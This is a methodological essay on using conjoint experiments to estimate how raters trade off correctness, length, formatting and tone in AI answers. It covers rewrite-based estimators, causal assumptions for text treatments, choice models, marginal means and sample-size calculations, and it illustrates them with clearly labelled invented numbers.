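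An experiment that tests only two levels of an attribute can't reveal an optimum between them. If raters like 100 words best and dislike 50 and 200 equally, an experiment that compares only 50 with 200 will find no effect of length. The small conjoint study of care robots in *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) would have missed most of the effect of size if it had compared only small and large robots. Its 55 participants chose between AI-generated pictures of robots that varied in size, design style, means of movement and location. Medium robots had a part-worth of +0.83, large ones −0.34 and small ones −0.48. Size accounted for 41% of the total importance, more than any other attribute. Without the medium robots, and with everything else unchanged, it would have accounted for about 7%.

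Length should therefore have at least three levels, such as 50, 100 and 200 words, which brings the full design to 24 profiles. Lin and Stufken give a 12-profile arrangement for one three-level attribute and up to four two-level ones, but its main effects are no longer free of two-way interactions. Mirror pairs stop working for the middle level, because 100 words has no opposite. Three levels can reveal a peak in the middle, but checking the shape of the curve takes a fourth, because a parabola fits any three points exactly.

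Some combinations may look odd, such as a 50-word answer with three headings. In an experiment on immigration, Hainmueller and colleagues excluded odd combinations by ruling out doctors and research scientists without at least two years of college. An experiment that excludes combinations cannot measure effects involving them without further assumptions. In the eight-profile design, removing the two short formatted answers would leave six, and length and formatting would have a correlation of 0.5, which would bring back much of the collinearity the experiment was supposed to remove.

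It's better to choose levels that fit together than to rule out combinations afterward. For example, a bold phrase and two bullet points look normal in a 50-word answer. Bansak and colleagues avoided restrictions in their candidate experiment by choosing levels that could all plausibly occur together. Whether levels fit also depends on the question, since hedging seems natural when someone asks why a houseplant is dying but odd when they ask for the capital of France.

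The number of attributes involves a similar compromise. With too few, respondents may use an attribute they can see to guess at one that is missing, which Bansak and colleagues call masking. For example, a rater might take hedging as a sign that the writer is not an expert, and the weight of tone would then include the value of expertise. But too many attributes can lead people to stop paying attention. Brauner's software allows at most six for this reason, while Bansak and colleagues report that online respondents cope well with ten or more. Both limits come mainly from studies that display attributes in a table. In a written answer, an extra attribute gives the rater more to read only if it makes the text longer, so the number of texts to write is likely to be the tighter constraint.

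### Questions, screens and votes

An experiment on the boiling-water question alone would measure preferences about eight particular texts. If the long correct answer contained a clumsy sentence, every rater would see it, and the clumsiness would count against length. Brauner points out that using one text or picture per profile turns such quirks into systematic errors, which don't average out as more people take part, and suggests making several versions of each profile. Using many questions provides these versions and also tests whether the weights hold beyond a single topic.

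Each rater should see each question only once, since seeing it again would give them another chance to work out the answer. With the two added answers, the running example has six pairs per question, four of them mirror pairs and two that differ only in length. Six versions of the questionnaire could rotate these pairs so that every rater judges 24 questions and sees each of the six types of pair four times. The length-only pairs also keep raters from learning to expect exactly one right answer in every pair.

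Bansak and colleagues cite evidence that online respondents can complete 30 tasks without a detectable drop in response quality. However, those respondents were comparing tables, whereas the 24 pairs of answers here would contain about 3,600 words and take about 15 minutes to read, not counting time to think. Pooling choices across tasks also assumes that earlier tasks don't affect later choices. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend checking this by comparing results from the first task with those from the rest.

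A computer should decide at random which answer appears on the left. If the correct answer were always there, any preference for the left would count as a preference for correctness. A bias that led raters to choose the left of two equal answers 55% of the time would then raise the estimated weight of correctness from 0.85 to 1.05. With random positions, the bias is not systematically related to any attribute, and the analyst can estimate it separately.

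Raters can choose between two answers, score each one, or do both. A forced choice matches the format of preference data and may make raters think harder about trade-offs. Scores show whether a rater considered both answers good or both terrible, and they can reveal interactions that mirror pairs hide. Bansak and colleagues find that the two methods often, but not always, give similar results, and recommend collecting both. It would be sensible to use choices for the main estimates and have a separate group score single answers, because raters who see two answers together may partly score each one relative to the other.

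### Describing an attribute or showing it

Most conjoint studies tell people what the attributes are. An example in *Discrete Choice / Conjoint Analysis*, part of the documentation for Potato, a tool for collecting human judgements, applies this approach to AI. People choose between assistants described on cards by attributes such as "Response Length: Brief (1-2 sentences)", tone, and whether the assistant cites sources, but they don't read any answers. These are called described attributes, whereas embodied attributes are present in an answer that the rater reads.

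Described attributes are easy to produce and vary, and they suit questions about which settings a product should offer. They can't measure how raters trade correctness against presentation, because a card that says "Correct: no" reveals what raters are supposed to find out for themselves, and almost everyone would reject that answer. In real preference data, wrong answers win partly because raters don't notice the mistake. The weight of correctness should therefore include both how often raters notice mistakes and how much they care about them.

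It is also unclear what people imagine when they read a label. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues built a measurable text feature to match each quality that participants had rated for importance, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. On average, people who considered a quality more important did not give detectably more weight to the matching feature. But most of these features were poor measures of what participants perceived, and the number of cautionary phrases had almost no association with how safe an answer seemed. The result therefore shows how hard it is to match a word like "safe" to a property of a text, and doesn't show that people misreport their priorities. "Brief" is less ambiguous, though one person may picture ten words and another a hundred.

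A table may make an attribute more noticeable than it would be in ordinary reading. Bansak and colleagues describe a validation study in which the same attributes had consistently weaker effects in a paragraph than in a table. They prefer tables because the table results came closer to real votes on Swiss citizenship applications and tables seemed to hold people's attention better. For AI answers, the weaker effects are a reason to use paragraphs. Raters read these answers as text and may skim them, so an effect that weakens when people have to read is weaker in the preference data too.

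Brauner's software can produce embodied attributes by having a language model vary a text's style to fit each profile, instead of describing the profile in words. The published demonstration used only the robot pictures, and the software has no automatic check that a generated text or picture matches its intended profile. A model asked to make an answer more confident may also shorten it or remove a useful caveat, and the rater's choice would then also reflect those changes.

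## How can one attribute of an answer be changed while the rest stays the same?

On a product card, the price can go from $20 to $30 without affecting any other line. Length is harder to change on its own, because extra words need some content. Here is a short answer to the boiling-water question:

> Water boils at a lower temperature on the mountain because air pressure falls with altitude. At 3,000 metres, it boils at about 90 °C.

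A writer could double the length of an answer about water's boiling point at altitude by restating the conclusion, by adding that pasta takes longer to cook there, or by warning that the weather also affects air pressure. Restating the conclusion adds only words, but the cooking tip and the warning also add information, which raters may value regardless of length.

The designer has to define "long" before anyone writes an answer. To test whether length affects ratings apart from substance, it's better to keep the claims the same in the short and long versions and treat completeness as a separate attribute.

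*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) draws a similar line between content and style. A lecturer who wants more students can describe a statistics course in livelier terms, but can't change its subject to organic chemistry. For AI answers, the content can be a list of claims that the designer writes first and every version has to follow.

### Five ways to write the versions

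The easiest method is to ask a model the same question under different style instructions, as Hosking and colleagues did with preambles that set how assertive an answer should sound. But the answers may have little in common except the question, and the instruction often changes more than the intended style. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026), answers prompted to be concise won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise. Prompts for "detailed", "outgoing" and "expert" answers all tended to make the answers longer.

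Instructions to use plain language had a larger effect in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026). By the paper's measure, answers from a Llama model became 33.1% worse and those from a Qwen model 50.1% worse. Some of this effect was intended, since the instruction ruled out technical jargon. But an experimenter who used the instruction to vary only the vocabulary would also have changed how much the answers covered.

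Rewriting a finished answer preserves more of its content, which is why Bharadwaj and colleagues used rewritten pairs. However, models tend to correct other things as they rewrite. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to change one attribute and "nothing else", but it nearly always corrected typos as well. If the text was itself a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it. Some texts also lack the attribute being changed. A neutral query about folding clothes, rewritten for sentiment and then rewritten back, became a question about whether they should be "frustratingly square".

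Such side effects are hard to separate later. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), researchers trained models on answers rewritten in a less hedged style, which also cut the median length from 1,076 characters to 143. To test whether style or length explained a side effect of the training, they did three more training runs on answers with the shorter lengths but not the new style. The average result fell between those of the two original groups, so neither style nor length explained the side effect on its own.

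Editing by hand gives the writer more control, but an editor who knows the hypothesis may put more care into one version than the other. Hand editing is also slow, so researchers tend to make few texts. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (Ben-Michael and Branson, 2026) discusses a study of bystanders that used four professionally made videos of a crime. The producers varied the race of the actors and kept the location and other details the same. That made the effect of race easier to isolate, but the results may not hold for other depictions of a crime.

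A program can strip markdown, the symbols that produce bold text, headings and bullets, without changing a word, but the result may still read worse than an ordinary paragraph. A bullet such as "Pressure: lower at altitude" becomes a sentence fragment, and a table becomes a string of numbers. A careless program can also introduce an error by treating the asterisks in 2\*3\*4 as italics and leaving 234. A safer method is to write complete sentences that work both as a paragraph and as bullet points. The bulleted version will still take up more of the screen, so it may look longer even when the word counts match.

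Claims in an answer depend on one another, so changing one can make the answer contradict itself. If only "lower" were changed to "higher" in the short answer above, it would state that water boils at a higher temperature on the mountain, at about 90 °C. A rater could then reject it for the contradiction without knowing any physics. A consistent wrong answer also needs a false temperature and a false explanation, which makes three errors instead of one. Either kind is usable, but they test different things, so the designer should use the same kind throughout. The error should also appear in the same place in the short and long versions. If it comes first in one and last in the other, the effect of its position could look like an interaction between correctness and length.

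### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues developed RATE, short for rewrite-based attribute treatment estimators, to measure how reward models respond to an attribute when the rewrites are imperfect. It has five steps:

1. Take an answer and record whether it has the attribute, for example whether it is long.
2. Have a language model switch the attribute and leave everything else alone.
3. Have the same model switch the attribute back in the rewritten answer.
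4. Score the two rewrites with the reward model and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
5. Average the differences over many answers.

The original answer plays no part in the comparison. In notation, if R is the reward and Re(y, 1) is answer y rewritten to have the attribute, the estimate for an answer that starts without it is

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

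Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute that should not affect the reward, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and received a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" and also fixed the typos, which raised the reward to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. When GPT-4o switched the opening back to "It was great", the reward stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites were free of typos, so the difference between them was zero. Over the full set of reviews, RATE's estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the estimate from a single rewrite became increasingly wrong.

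The choice of comparison can reverse the sign of an estimate. One answer about why people shake their limbs after stretching had about 70 words and a reward of 0.113. GPT-4o's longer version had about 115 words and a reward of 0.127, which suggests that length helps. But when GPT-4o shortened that version, the result had about 55 words and a reward of 0.138, which suggests that length hurts. Both rewrites fixed a grammatical slip in the original, so comparing the original with only one rewrite would attribute the effect of that fix to length. The two comparisons also covered different ranges of length, so a conjoint experiment needs word targets, not just instructions to write more or less.

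RATE removes the effect of accidental changes only if they are equally likely in both directions of rewriting. Fixing typos meets this condition, but adding facts while lengthening an answer doesn't. Suppose 50 extra words are worth 0.2 on their own, and GPT-4o fills them with two new facts worth 0.15 each. If GPT-4o removes those facts when it shortens the answer again, RATE will estimate the value of length as 0.5. Raters would choose the longer version 62% of the time, compared with 55% if it contained no new facts.

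Some changes also can't be undone. GPT-4o made a summary of anxiety treatments less helpful by reducing it to "There are pills and talking." When told to make that more helpful, it asked for more details, because the information was gone. This reply got a slightly lower reward than the unhelpful version, so helpfulness appeared to have no value. RATE is therefore better suited to tone or formatting than to correctness or completeness.

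RATE also assumes that accidental changes add the same amount to the reward whether or not the answer has the attribute. If typos do more harm in long answers than in short ones, the result applies only to tidy answers.

For several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the apparent bias towards length may be mainly an artefact of the plain comparison. But RATE measures the effect of how GPT-4o lengthens an answer when told to change nothing else. If GPT-4o mostly adds padding, this could have no effect on a reward model's scores even if the model favours long answers that people or models write in the ordinary way.

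An experiment with human raters can borrow RATE's main idea by comparing rewrites only with other rewrites, not with original answers. For each question, one model can produce all ten versions from the same starting text, rewriting each version the same number of times. This would adapt the method, which Reber and colleagues tested only on automated scorers.

### Texts as treatments

Even with careful rewriting, a computer can only randomise which text a rater sees, not length itself. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, describe this problem using a codebook function, g, which turns a text into a short list of attributes, such as "correct, long, plain, confident". The researcher wants to measure the effect of one of those attributes, which Egami and colleagues call a latent property of the text.

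Let X be the text a rater sees and Yᵢ(x) the response rater i would give to text x. Moving from the effect of a text to the effect of an attribute takes four assumptions:

| Assumption | Notation | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | Yᵢ depends only on rater i's own text | What other raters see makes no difference |
| Random assignment | Yᵢ(x) is independent of X | Raters' tastes don't affect which text they get |
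| Common support | P(g(X) = z) > 0 for every z | Every combination of attributes can appear |
| Sufficiency | if g(x) = g(x′), then E[Yᵢ(x)] = E[Yᵢ(x′)] | Texts with the same coded attributes get the same average response |

Showing texts separately and at random satisfies the first two assumptions. Common support depends on the design, and a fractional factorial relies on assumptions about interactions instead. Randomisation cannot guarantee sufficiency, because the codebook may omit details that affect how people respond. Egami and colleagues give the example of two candidate biographies that both mention military service, one of which adds a dishonourable discharge. A codebook that records only "served in the military" treats the biographies as identical, although voters would judge them differently.

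A weaker version of sufficiency allows quirks of wording that affect raters, provided the quirks are unrelated to the coded attributes on average. Clumsy sentences that are equally common in long and short answers would make the estimates noisier but not biased. Extra facts that appear mainly in long answers would bias the estimated weight of length.

Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, write the response as Y(t, u), where t is the attribute under study and u is everything else in the text that affects the response. The effect they want is

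τ = E[Y(1, U) − Y(0, U)],

the average change when t changes and u does not. If the effect of t is the same for every text, the plain difference between the two groups equals τ plus a bias:

E[Y(0, U) | T = 1] − E[Y(0, U) | T = 0].

The bias is how much better the texts with the attribute would do than the other texts even without it. In the earlier example, τ is 0.2 and the two extra facts contribute a bias of 0.3.

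Imai and Nakamura's main assumption is separability. It must be possible to change one attribute (t) without changing the others (u), and neither may be a function of the other. Length and the number of claims can be separated because a writer can say the same thing in more words. Tone and correctness are harder to separate. "I think it boils at a higher temperature" is wrong, but it is less misleading than the same claim without "I think", so hedging changes how wrong the answer is as well as how it sounds.

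### Adjusting for accidental changes

If the versions differ in unintended ways, an analyst can try to adjust for the differences after raters have voted. One way is to hold fixed each answer's embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. This fails if the embedding captures everything about the answer, including its length, because the analyst then has no long and short answers with the same embedding to compare.

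Imai and Nakamura avoid this by training a neural network to compress the embedding into a smaller summary, which they call a deconfounder. The summary is meant to keep information that helps predict the response, other than the attribute itself. They then compare texts with and without the attribute that have similar summaries. Using data from an earlier experiment in which people rated biographies of congressional candidates from 0 to 100, they estimated that a military background raised ratings by 4.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two older methods gave estimates of −4.3 and +45.7 points on the same data.

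The older estimates look less believable, but nobody knows the true effect on those ratings. Imai and Nakamura also ran simulations in which they knew the true effect. Their method worked well when the attribute could be separated from the rest of the text and badly when it couldn't. They recommend checking how well the summary predicts whether a text has the attribute, because a nearly perfect prediction suggests that the texts can't be compared fairly. The simulations used at least 1,000 texts, so the method may be unreliable with the 240 answers in the running example.

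In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) instead remove the part of the embedding that the attribute can predict and adjust for the rest. Under their assumptions, the remaining error is at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the other features still differ between the groups and L is how strongly responses depend on those features. If long answers still contain two extra claims worth 0.15 each, the bound is 2 × 0.15 × 2 = 0.6, three times the assumed value of length.

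This method can remove substance from the embedding along with length. If every long answer has two extra claims, for example, length predicts those claims, so the method removes them too, and the analyst can no longer adjust for them. Feldman and colleagues' tests would not reveal this problem, because their simulated responses depended on features from which they had already removed whatever the attribute could predict.

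### Balancing them before the experiment

Ben-Michael and Branson address the problem earlier, by choosing texts so that unintended features are balanced on average. For rewritten texts, let φ(x) be a list of measured features, and let T₁(x) and T₀(x) be versions of x with and without the attribute. The aim is to select starting texts for which the average of

φ(T₁(x)) − φ(T₀(x))

is close to zero. For example, a designer could write long and short answers to 40 questions, count the claims in each, and keep 24 questions on which the average difference is zero. A question where the long answer has one extra claim can offset another where it has one too few. This works only if a claim is worth about the same on both questions.

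Ben-Michael and Branson tried their approach on 21,630 social media comments, using a language model to remove profanity while preserving meaning, topic and style. About 6% of the rewritten comments still contained profanity. Others showed obvious signs of rewriting, such as the word "foolish", which rarely appeared in the real comments. To compensate, the method selected fewer comments of the kinds the model had changed most, so the result applies to a narrower set of texts. An experiment on AI answers might likewise drop questions where a longer answer has to be more complete, and such questions may be common in the preference data.

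For an experiment of this size, repairing the answers seems better than relying on either kind of statistical correction, because a designer can read 240 answers and rewrite the faulty ones. Balancing is useful for small differences that remain.

### Checking the answers before anyone votes

The designer needs manipulation checks to find out whether each rewrite changed the intended attribute and left the others alone. No published protocol appears to cover written AI answers in a full conjoint experiment, but the sources above suggest what one should include. The numbers below are invented to show what the checks might find for the boiling-water question:

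| | Short answer | Long answer, first draft | Long answer, second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Separate claims | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| False claims | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Confidence, rated 1–7 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Completeness, rated 1–7 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 4.6 |

To count the claims, two people who don't know the purpose of the experiment should divide each answer into statements that someone could check separately, then resolve any disagreements. The first draft fails because it has three extra claims. The counters should also check each answer against the designer's list, because a cooking tip could replace the explanation about air pressure without changing the number of claims.

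**Separate raters should judge each attribute.** They should see one answer at a time, without its profile, and should not take part in the main experiment. Here, they notice that a caveat has made the first draft sound less confident. With five ratings per answer on 24 questions and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error on an average difference between long and short answers is about 0.4 points, so a shift of 0.3 could fail to reach statistical significance. Twenty ratings per answer would reduce the margin to about 0.2. The designer should decide in advance how large a shift is acceptable.

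These ratings can change even when the rewrite has succeeded. The second draft makes the same claims as the short answer but still seems more complete, perhaps because people take length as a sign of completeness. If so, removing that difference would remove part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure. The same may be true of the concise answers that seemed less expert. The decision to rewrite an answer for completeness or expertise should therefore be based on counts of words, claims and errors, while ratings of those qualities can help explain the votes.

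Every version needs fact-checking, the correct answers as much as the wrong ones, because a model can add an error while changing the tone. The only errors in a wrong answer should be the planted one and any false claims needed to support it. The checker should also note whether a reader could spot the planted error from a contradiction in the text.

**Some profiles should have several wordings.** Two wordings with the same attributes should win equally often against the same opponent. If one wins 60% of the time and the other 45%, with enough votes to rule out chance, the wordings differ in something important that the codebook has missed. This comparison directly tests the stricter version of sufficiency. A second wording of all ten answers on six of the 24 questions would add only 60 texts. If one set comes from a human editor and the other from a model, the designer can also see whether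 the weight raters give to length depends on who lengthened the answers.

The designer should finish these checks and fix the coding of every answer before looking at the main votes. Egami and colleagues warn that researchers who revise a codebook after seeing responses can mistake noise for an effect, and recommend developing it on separate data. Dropping answers that "didn't work" after seeing the votes carries the same risk. If an answer fails a check and can't be repaired, the designer should replace the whole question, since removing one version would break up its mirror pair.

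## How do raters' choices become weights, and how many are needed?

Once the votes are in, the analyst has a list of pairs with a winner for each. Turning the list into weights takes a model of how raters choose. The usual one is the random utility model. Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026), in *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data*, apply the version that the economist Daniel McFadden set out in 1974:

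U = V + ε, where V is the sum of the answer's part-worths

U, the utility, is how much a rater likes an answer at the moment of voting. The ε covers everything the part-worths leave out, such as a phrase that happens to appeal or a lapse of attention. The rater picks the answer with the higher U. If ε follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), independently for each answer, then the log-odds of choosing A over B are the difference between the two sums:

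ln(P(A) / P(B)) = V(A) − V(B)

This is the Bradley-Terry model with each score split into parts. Acharya and colleagues note that other common distributions for ε give nearly the same results. The assumption that each score is the sum of its parts matters much more than the choice of distribution.

### Solving the four mirror pairs

Suppose raters had judged the four mirror pairs for the boiling-water question, with these invented results:

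| The correct answer is | It wins (invented) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| long, formatted, confident | 90% | 2.197 |
| long, plain, hedged | 65% | 0.619 |
| short, formatted, hedged | 50% | 0 |
| short, plain, confident | 55% | 0.201 |

The opponent is always wrong and has the opposite length, format and tone. Only differences in utility affect a choice, so the analyst can set the part-worths of "wrong", "short", "plain" and "hedged" to zero. The part-worths of the other four levels are then the weights. To find the weight of length, add the log-odds from the rows where the correct answer is long, subtract those where it is short, and divide by four. The other weights come from similar sums:

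| Weight | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | (2.197 + 0.619 + 0 + 0.201) / 4 | 0.75 |
| Length | (2.197 + 0.619 − 0 − 0.201) / 4 | 0.65 |
| Formatting | (2.197 − 0.619 + 0 − 0.201) / 4 | 0.34 |
| Confidence | (2.197 − 0.619 − 0 + 0.201) / 4 | 0.44 |

Length has 87% as much weight as correctness. These raters would choose a correct answer over an otherwise identical wrong one 68% of the time, and a long answer over an otherwise identical short one 66% of the time. In the third pair, the votes split evenly because the wrong answer's length and confident tone offset its mistake and lack of formatting.

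Counting the votes provides a simple check. Correct answers win 90%, 65%, 50% and 55% of the votes in the four pairs, an average of 65%. Long answers win 90%, 65%, 50% and 45%, an average of 62.5%. The averages are 57.5% for confident answers and 55% for formatted ones, so the order is the same as before.

Neither calculation tests whether the parts add up, because four weights can fit any four win rates exactly. A real analysis would include other kinds of pairs and use logistic regression, which finds the weights that make all the votes as likely as possible. If some pairs then had win rates far from the fitted ones, that would be a reason to doubt the model.

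### Marginal means and the AMCE

Political scientists usually report percentages instead of log-odds. The marginal mean of a level is the chance that respondents choose a profile with that level, averaged over everything else. The AMCE is the difference between two marginal means. Let Y be 1 for an answer the rater chose and 0 for one the rater rejected. If a computer draws every attribute independently at random, then

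marginal mean of long answers: μ(long) = E[Y | long]

AMCE of length: μ(long) − μ(short)

Hainmueller and colleagues explain the average marginal component effect (AMCE) through a hypothetical calculation. For length, it compares the chance that raters choose a long answer over a particular competing answer with the chance that they choose it when it is shortened and nothing else changes. The AMCE is the average difference between these two chances over every combination of the other attributes and every competing answer.

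The analyst estimates the AMCE with an ordinary linear regression of Y on the attribute levels. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* that this works even if raters combine attributes in ways that a sum of part-worths can't describe, provided the attributes were drawn independently. That is the main reason to prefer the AMCE to part-worths.

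In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) use marginal means to report how 14,239 people in seven countries chose between proposals for regulating AI. Proposals that put safety first had a marginal mean 12 percentage points higher than those that put innovation first. The gaps for the other two attributes (public or private oversight, and national or international rules) were about a quarter as large.

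AMCEs can mislead when analysts use them to compare groups. Suppose answers of 50, 100 and 200 words win 40%, 55% and 55% of the time among novices, and 50% each among experts. The AMCE of a 200-word answer is 15 points for novices and zero for experts if the reference level is 50 words, but zero for both groups if it is 100 words. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019) warn in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* that the choice of reference level can change the sign, size and significance of such differences. They recommend comparing marginal means and running a single test for any difference between the groups.

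### Averages depend on what raters saw

In the mirror pairs, correct answers won 65% of the votes and wrong ones 35%, a gap of 30 points. If raters with the same weights judged pairs drawn at random from all 16 profiles, correct answers would win 58% and wrong ones 42%, for an AMCE of about 17 points. The gap shrinks because half of the random pairs contain two correct answers or two wrong ones, so a gap from mirror pairs is not comparable with an AMCE from a randomised study.

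The effect of length on an answer's chance of winning also depends on how evenly matched the pair is. A length weight of 0.65 raises that chance from 50% to 66% in an even match, but only from 90% to about 95% if the answer was already a strong favourite. An experiment with many lopsided pairs will therefore produce a smaller AMCE for length, even if raters give length the same weight in every pair.

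Interactions can make the average depend even more on the mix of profiles. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) found that 88% of the conjoint articles they reviewed in political science journals gave every level of an attribute equal probability. One such study had found almost no effect of gender on votes for congressional candidates (−0.09 percentage points for women). When de la Cuesta and colleagues reweighted the profiles to resemble actual members of Congress, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones. For presidential candidates, gender interacted little with the other attributes, and reweighting made little difference.

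An experiment in which half the answers are wrong has the same problem if most answers in the preference data are right. De la Cuesta and colleagues suggest drawing profiles in realistic proportions from the start or reweighting afterwards using a model with two-way interactions. Reweighting gives less precise estimates, but it seems better suited to AI answers, because drawing mostly correct answers would leave few votes on wrong ones.

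An attribute's importance depends on how it is measured. Acharya and colleagues define it as the attribute's share of the variance in utility. In the invented example, the shares are 43% for correctness, 33% for length, 15% for confidence and 9% for formatting. Another common measure divides the gap between an attribute's highest and lowest part-worths by the sum of these gaps across all attributes. The shares are then 34%, 30%, 20% and 16%, in the same order.

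Both measures are subject to the range effect. If every extra word is worth the same, shortening the long answers from 100 words to 75 would halve the weight of length, from 87% to 43% of the weight of correctness. Lengthening them to 150 words instead would double the original weight, making length seem much more important than correctness.

### Exchange rates

An exchange rate avoids part of this problem by stating how much of one attribute makes up for another. In marketing, the second attribute is usually price, and the textbook chapter *Preference Measurement* explains that analysts use the price coefficient to convert utility into money. AI answers in an experiment have no price, but word count can take its place. In the example, 50 extra words are worth 0.65, or 0.013 each, so it takes about 58 extra words to make up for the wrong conclusion. If every word is worth the same, this figure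 doesn't depend on whether the long answers had 75 words or 150.

Exchange rates also cancel out differences in noise. Part-worths are measured relative to the size of ε, so a group of raters who vote more erratically will have smaller weights on everything. Comparing raw weights might suggest that experts care more than novices about both correctness and length, when the experts were only more consistent. The exchange rate, in words per error, would be the same in both groups.

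Acharya and colleagues calculate similar rates from an experiment on how American voters weigh democratic principles against party loyalty. On average, voters would give up 93% of the benefit of having a candidate from their own party to avoid one who had prosecuted journalists, and 66% to avoid one who had gerrymandered ten seats.

The figure of 58 words is slightly outside the experiment's range, since no answer was more than 50 words longer than the one it was compared with. It also assumes that every extra word is worth the same, which the votes on Compar:IA give reason to doubt. And the rate applies only to errors like the reversed conclusion, so a different kind of error, such as a wrong date, would need its own rate.

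The estimate is also imprecise. With 200 independent votes on each mirror pair, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44 to 78 words.

A single rate can also misrepresent every rater. Suppose half of them give correctness a weight of 1.3 and length 0.2, while the other half give correctness 0.2 and length 1.1. The average weights are 0.75 and 0.65, as before, which again gives 58 words. But raters in the first group would need 325 extra words to accept the error, and those in the second only nine. The average of 325 and nine is 167, and neither 58 nor 167 matches either group's rate.

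Reporting how many raters would accept a specific trade may be more useful. Acharya and colleagues estimate that 40% of liberals and 88% of conservatives would accept a candidate who had prosecuted journalists if the candidate belonged to their party. In the invented example, half of the raters would accept the reversed conclusion in return for 50 extra words.

### When the weights are not fixed

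If extra length helps wrong answers more than correct ones, one weight for length is not enough. The analyst can add an interaction term and estimate its size from the pairs that differ only in length. Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of the time when both answers are wrong and 55% when both are correct. Length then has a weight of 0.85 in wrong answers and 0.20 in correct ones. Four attributes have six possible two-way interactions, so the analyst should decide before the experiment which ones to test.

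Some raters may not make trade-offs at all. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that a sum of part-worths can't describe people who reject any option with a particular flaw. Raters could easily treat factual errors this way. If 36% of raters spot the mistake and always reject the wrong answer, while the other 64% miss it and choose at random, the correct answer will win 68% of the time. A correctness weight of 0.75 would produce the same rate, but no amount of extra text would persuade the first group to choose the wrong answer. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher could ask raters after the last vote whether they had noticed any mistakes.

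Raters also differ in taste. A mixed logit model gives each rater a separate set of weights and assumes that these are normally distributed across raters. A hierarchical Bayesian model makes a similar assumption and estimates each rater's weights by combining that person's votes with the pattern in the whole group. If each rater casts only a few votes, both methods pull the individual estimates heavily towards the group average.

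Acharya and colleagues instead train a neural network to predict people's weights from characteristics such as age, education and political views. In one candidate experiment, an empathetic personality had almost no average effect, but 49% of respondents favoured it and 51% opposed it. Being male also had a small, statistically insignificant average effect, yet an estimated 83% of respondents preferred women, most of them only weakly. The network estimates the average preference of people with the same characteristics, so it misses any further variation among them. Acharya and colleagues also say there is no formal method yet for putting a margin of error on figures like the 83%.

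The average weight can even have the opposite sign from most raters' weights. If 60% of raters slightly prefer short answers (a length weight of −0.2) and 40% strongly prefer long ones (+1.0), long answers will win 56% of the votes. A reward model trained on those votes would favour long answers.

### Ties and careless votes

Many voting sites let raters declare a tie. Suppose that in 100 comparisons, the long answer wins 36, the short answer wins 24 and the other 40 are ties. Dropping the ties gives the long answer a 60% win rate, while counting each tie as half a win gives 56%. The analyst can also assume that raters declare a tie whenever the difference in utility is below some threshold, and estimate that threshold along with the weights. Under this assumption, with the same logistic curve, the long answer would win 57% of forced choices. The analyst should choose a rule before seeing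 the votes. Requiring raters to pick a winner avoids the problem.

Careless votes make every weight look smaller. If 20% of the votes on the four mirror pairs had been coin flips, the 90% win rate would have fallen to 82% and the 65% rate to 62%. The weight of correctness would then be 0.54 instead of 0.75, and the weight of length 0.46 instead of 0.65. The ratio of length's weight to correctness's would hardly change, falling from 87% to 85%.

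*Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated eight prominent conjoint studies and found that much of the variation in people's answers was effectively random. It proposes a correction for marginal means and average marginal component effects (AMCEs), which requires only one repeated task per respondent, according to the software guide *Correct Measurement-Error Bias*.

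In a simple model, every rater has a true preference in each pair but clicks the wrong answer with probability e. Two votes by the same rater on the same pair agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². If 75% of repeated votes agree, e is about 15%, and a true win rate of 62% would appear as 58%.

With AI answers, though, a repeated question gives the rater a second chance to spot an error in an answer, so a changed vote may reflect learning rather than carelessness. It would make sense to repeat the pair at the end with the sides swapped, and to choose a pair that differs only in presentation. The uncorrected figures are better for explaining what a reward model learned, because preference data include careless votes too, while the corrected figures are closer to what raters would choose if they were never careless.

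Some studies exclude raters who fail an attention check. The check could be a pair in which one answer is about a completely different question. It should not depend on spotting a factual error, because excluding everyone who misses errors would inflate the estimated weight of correctness.

### How many votes?

The number of votes depends on the smallest preference worth detecting. Suppose a researcher shows raters pairs that differ only in length and wants to tell a true win rate of p from 50%. With the usual 5% risk of a false positive and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists), the number of independent choices is about

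n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

For a 55% win rate, this gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 784. Halving the gap would quadruple the number.

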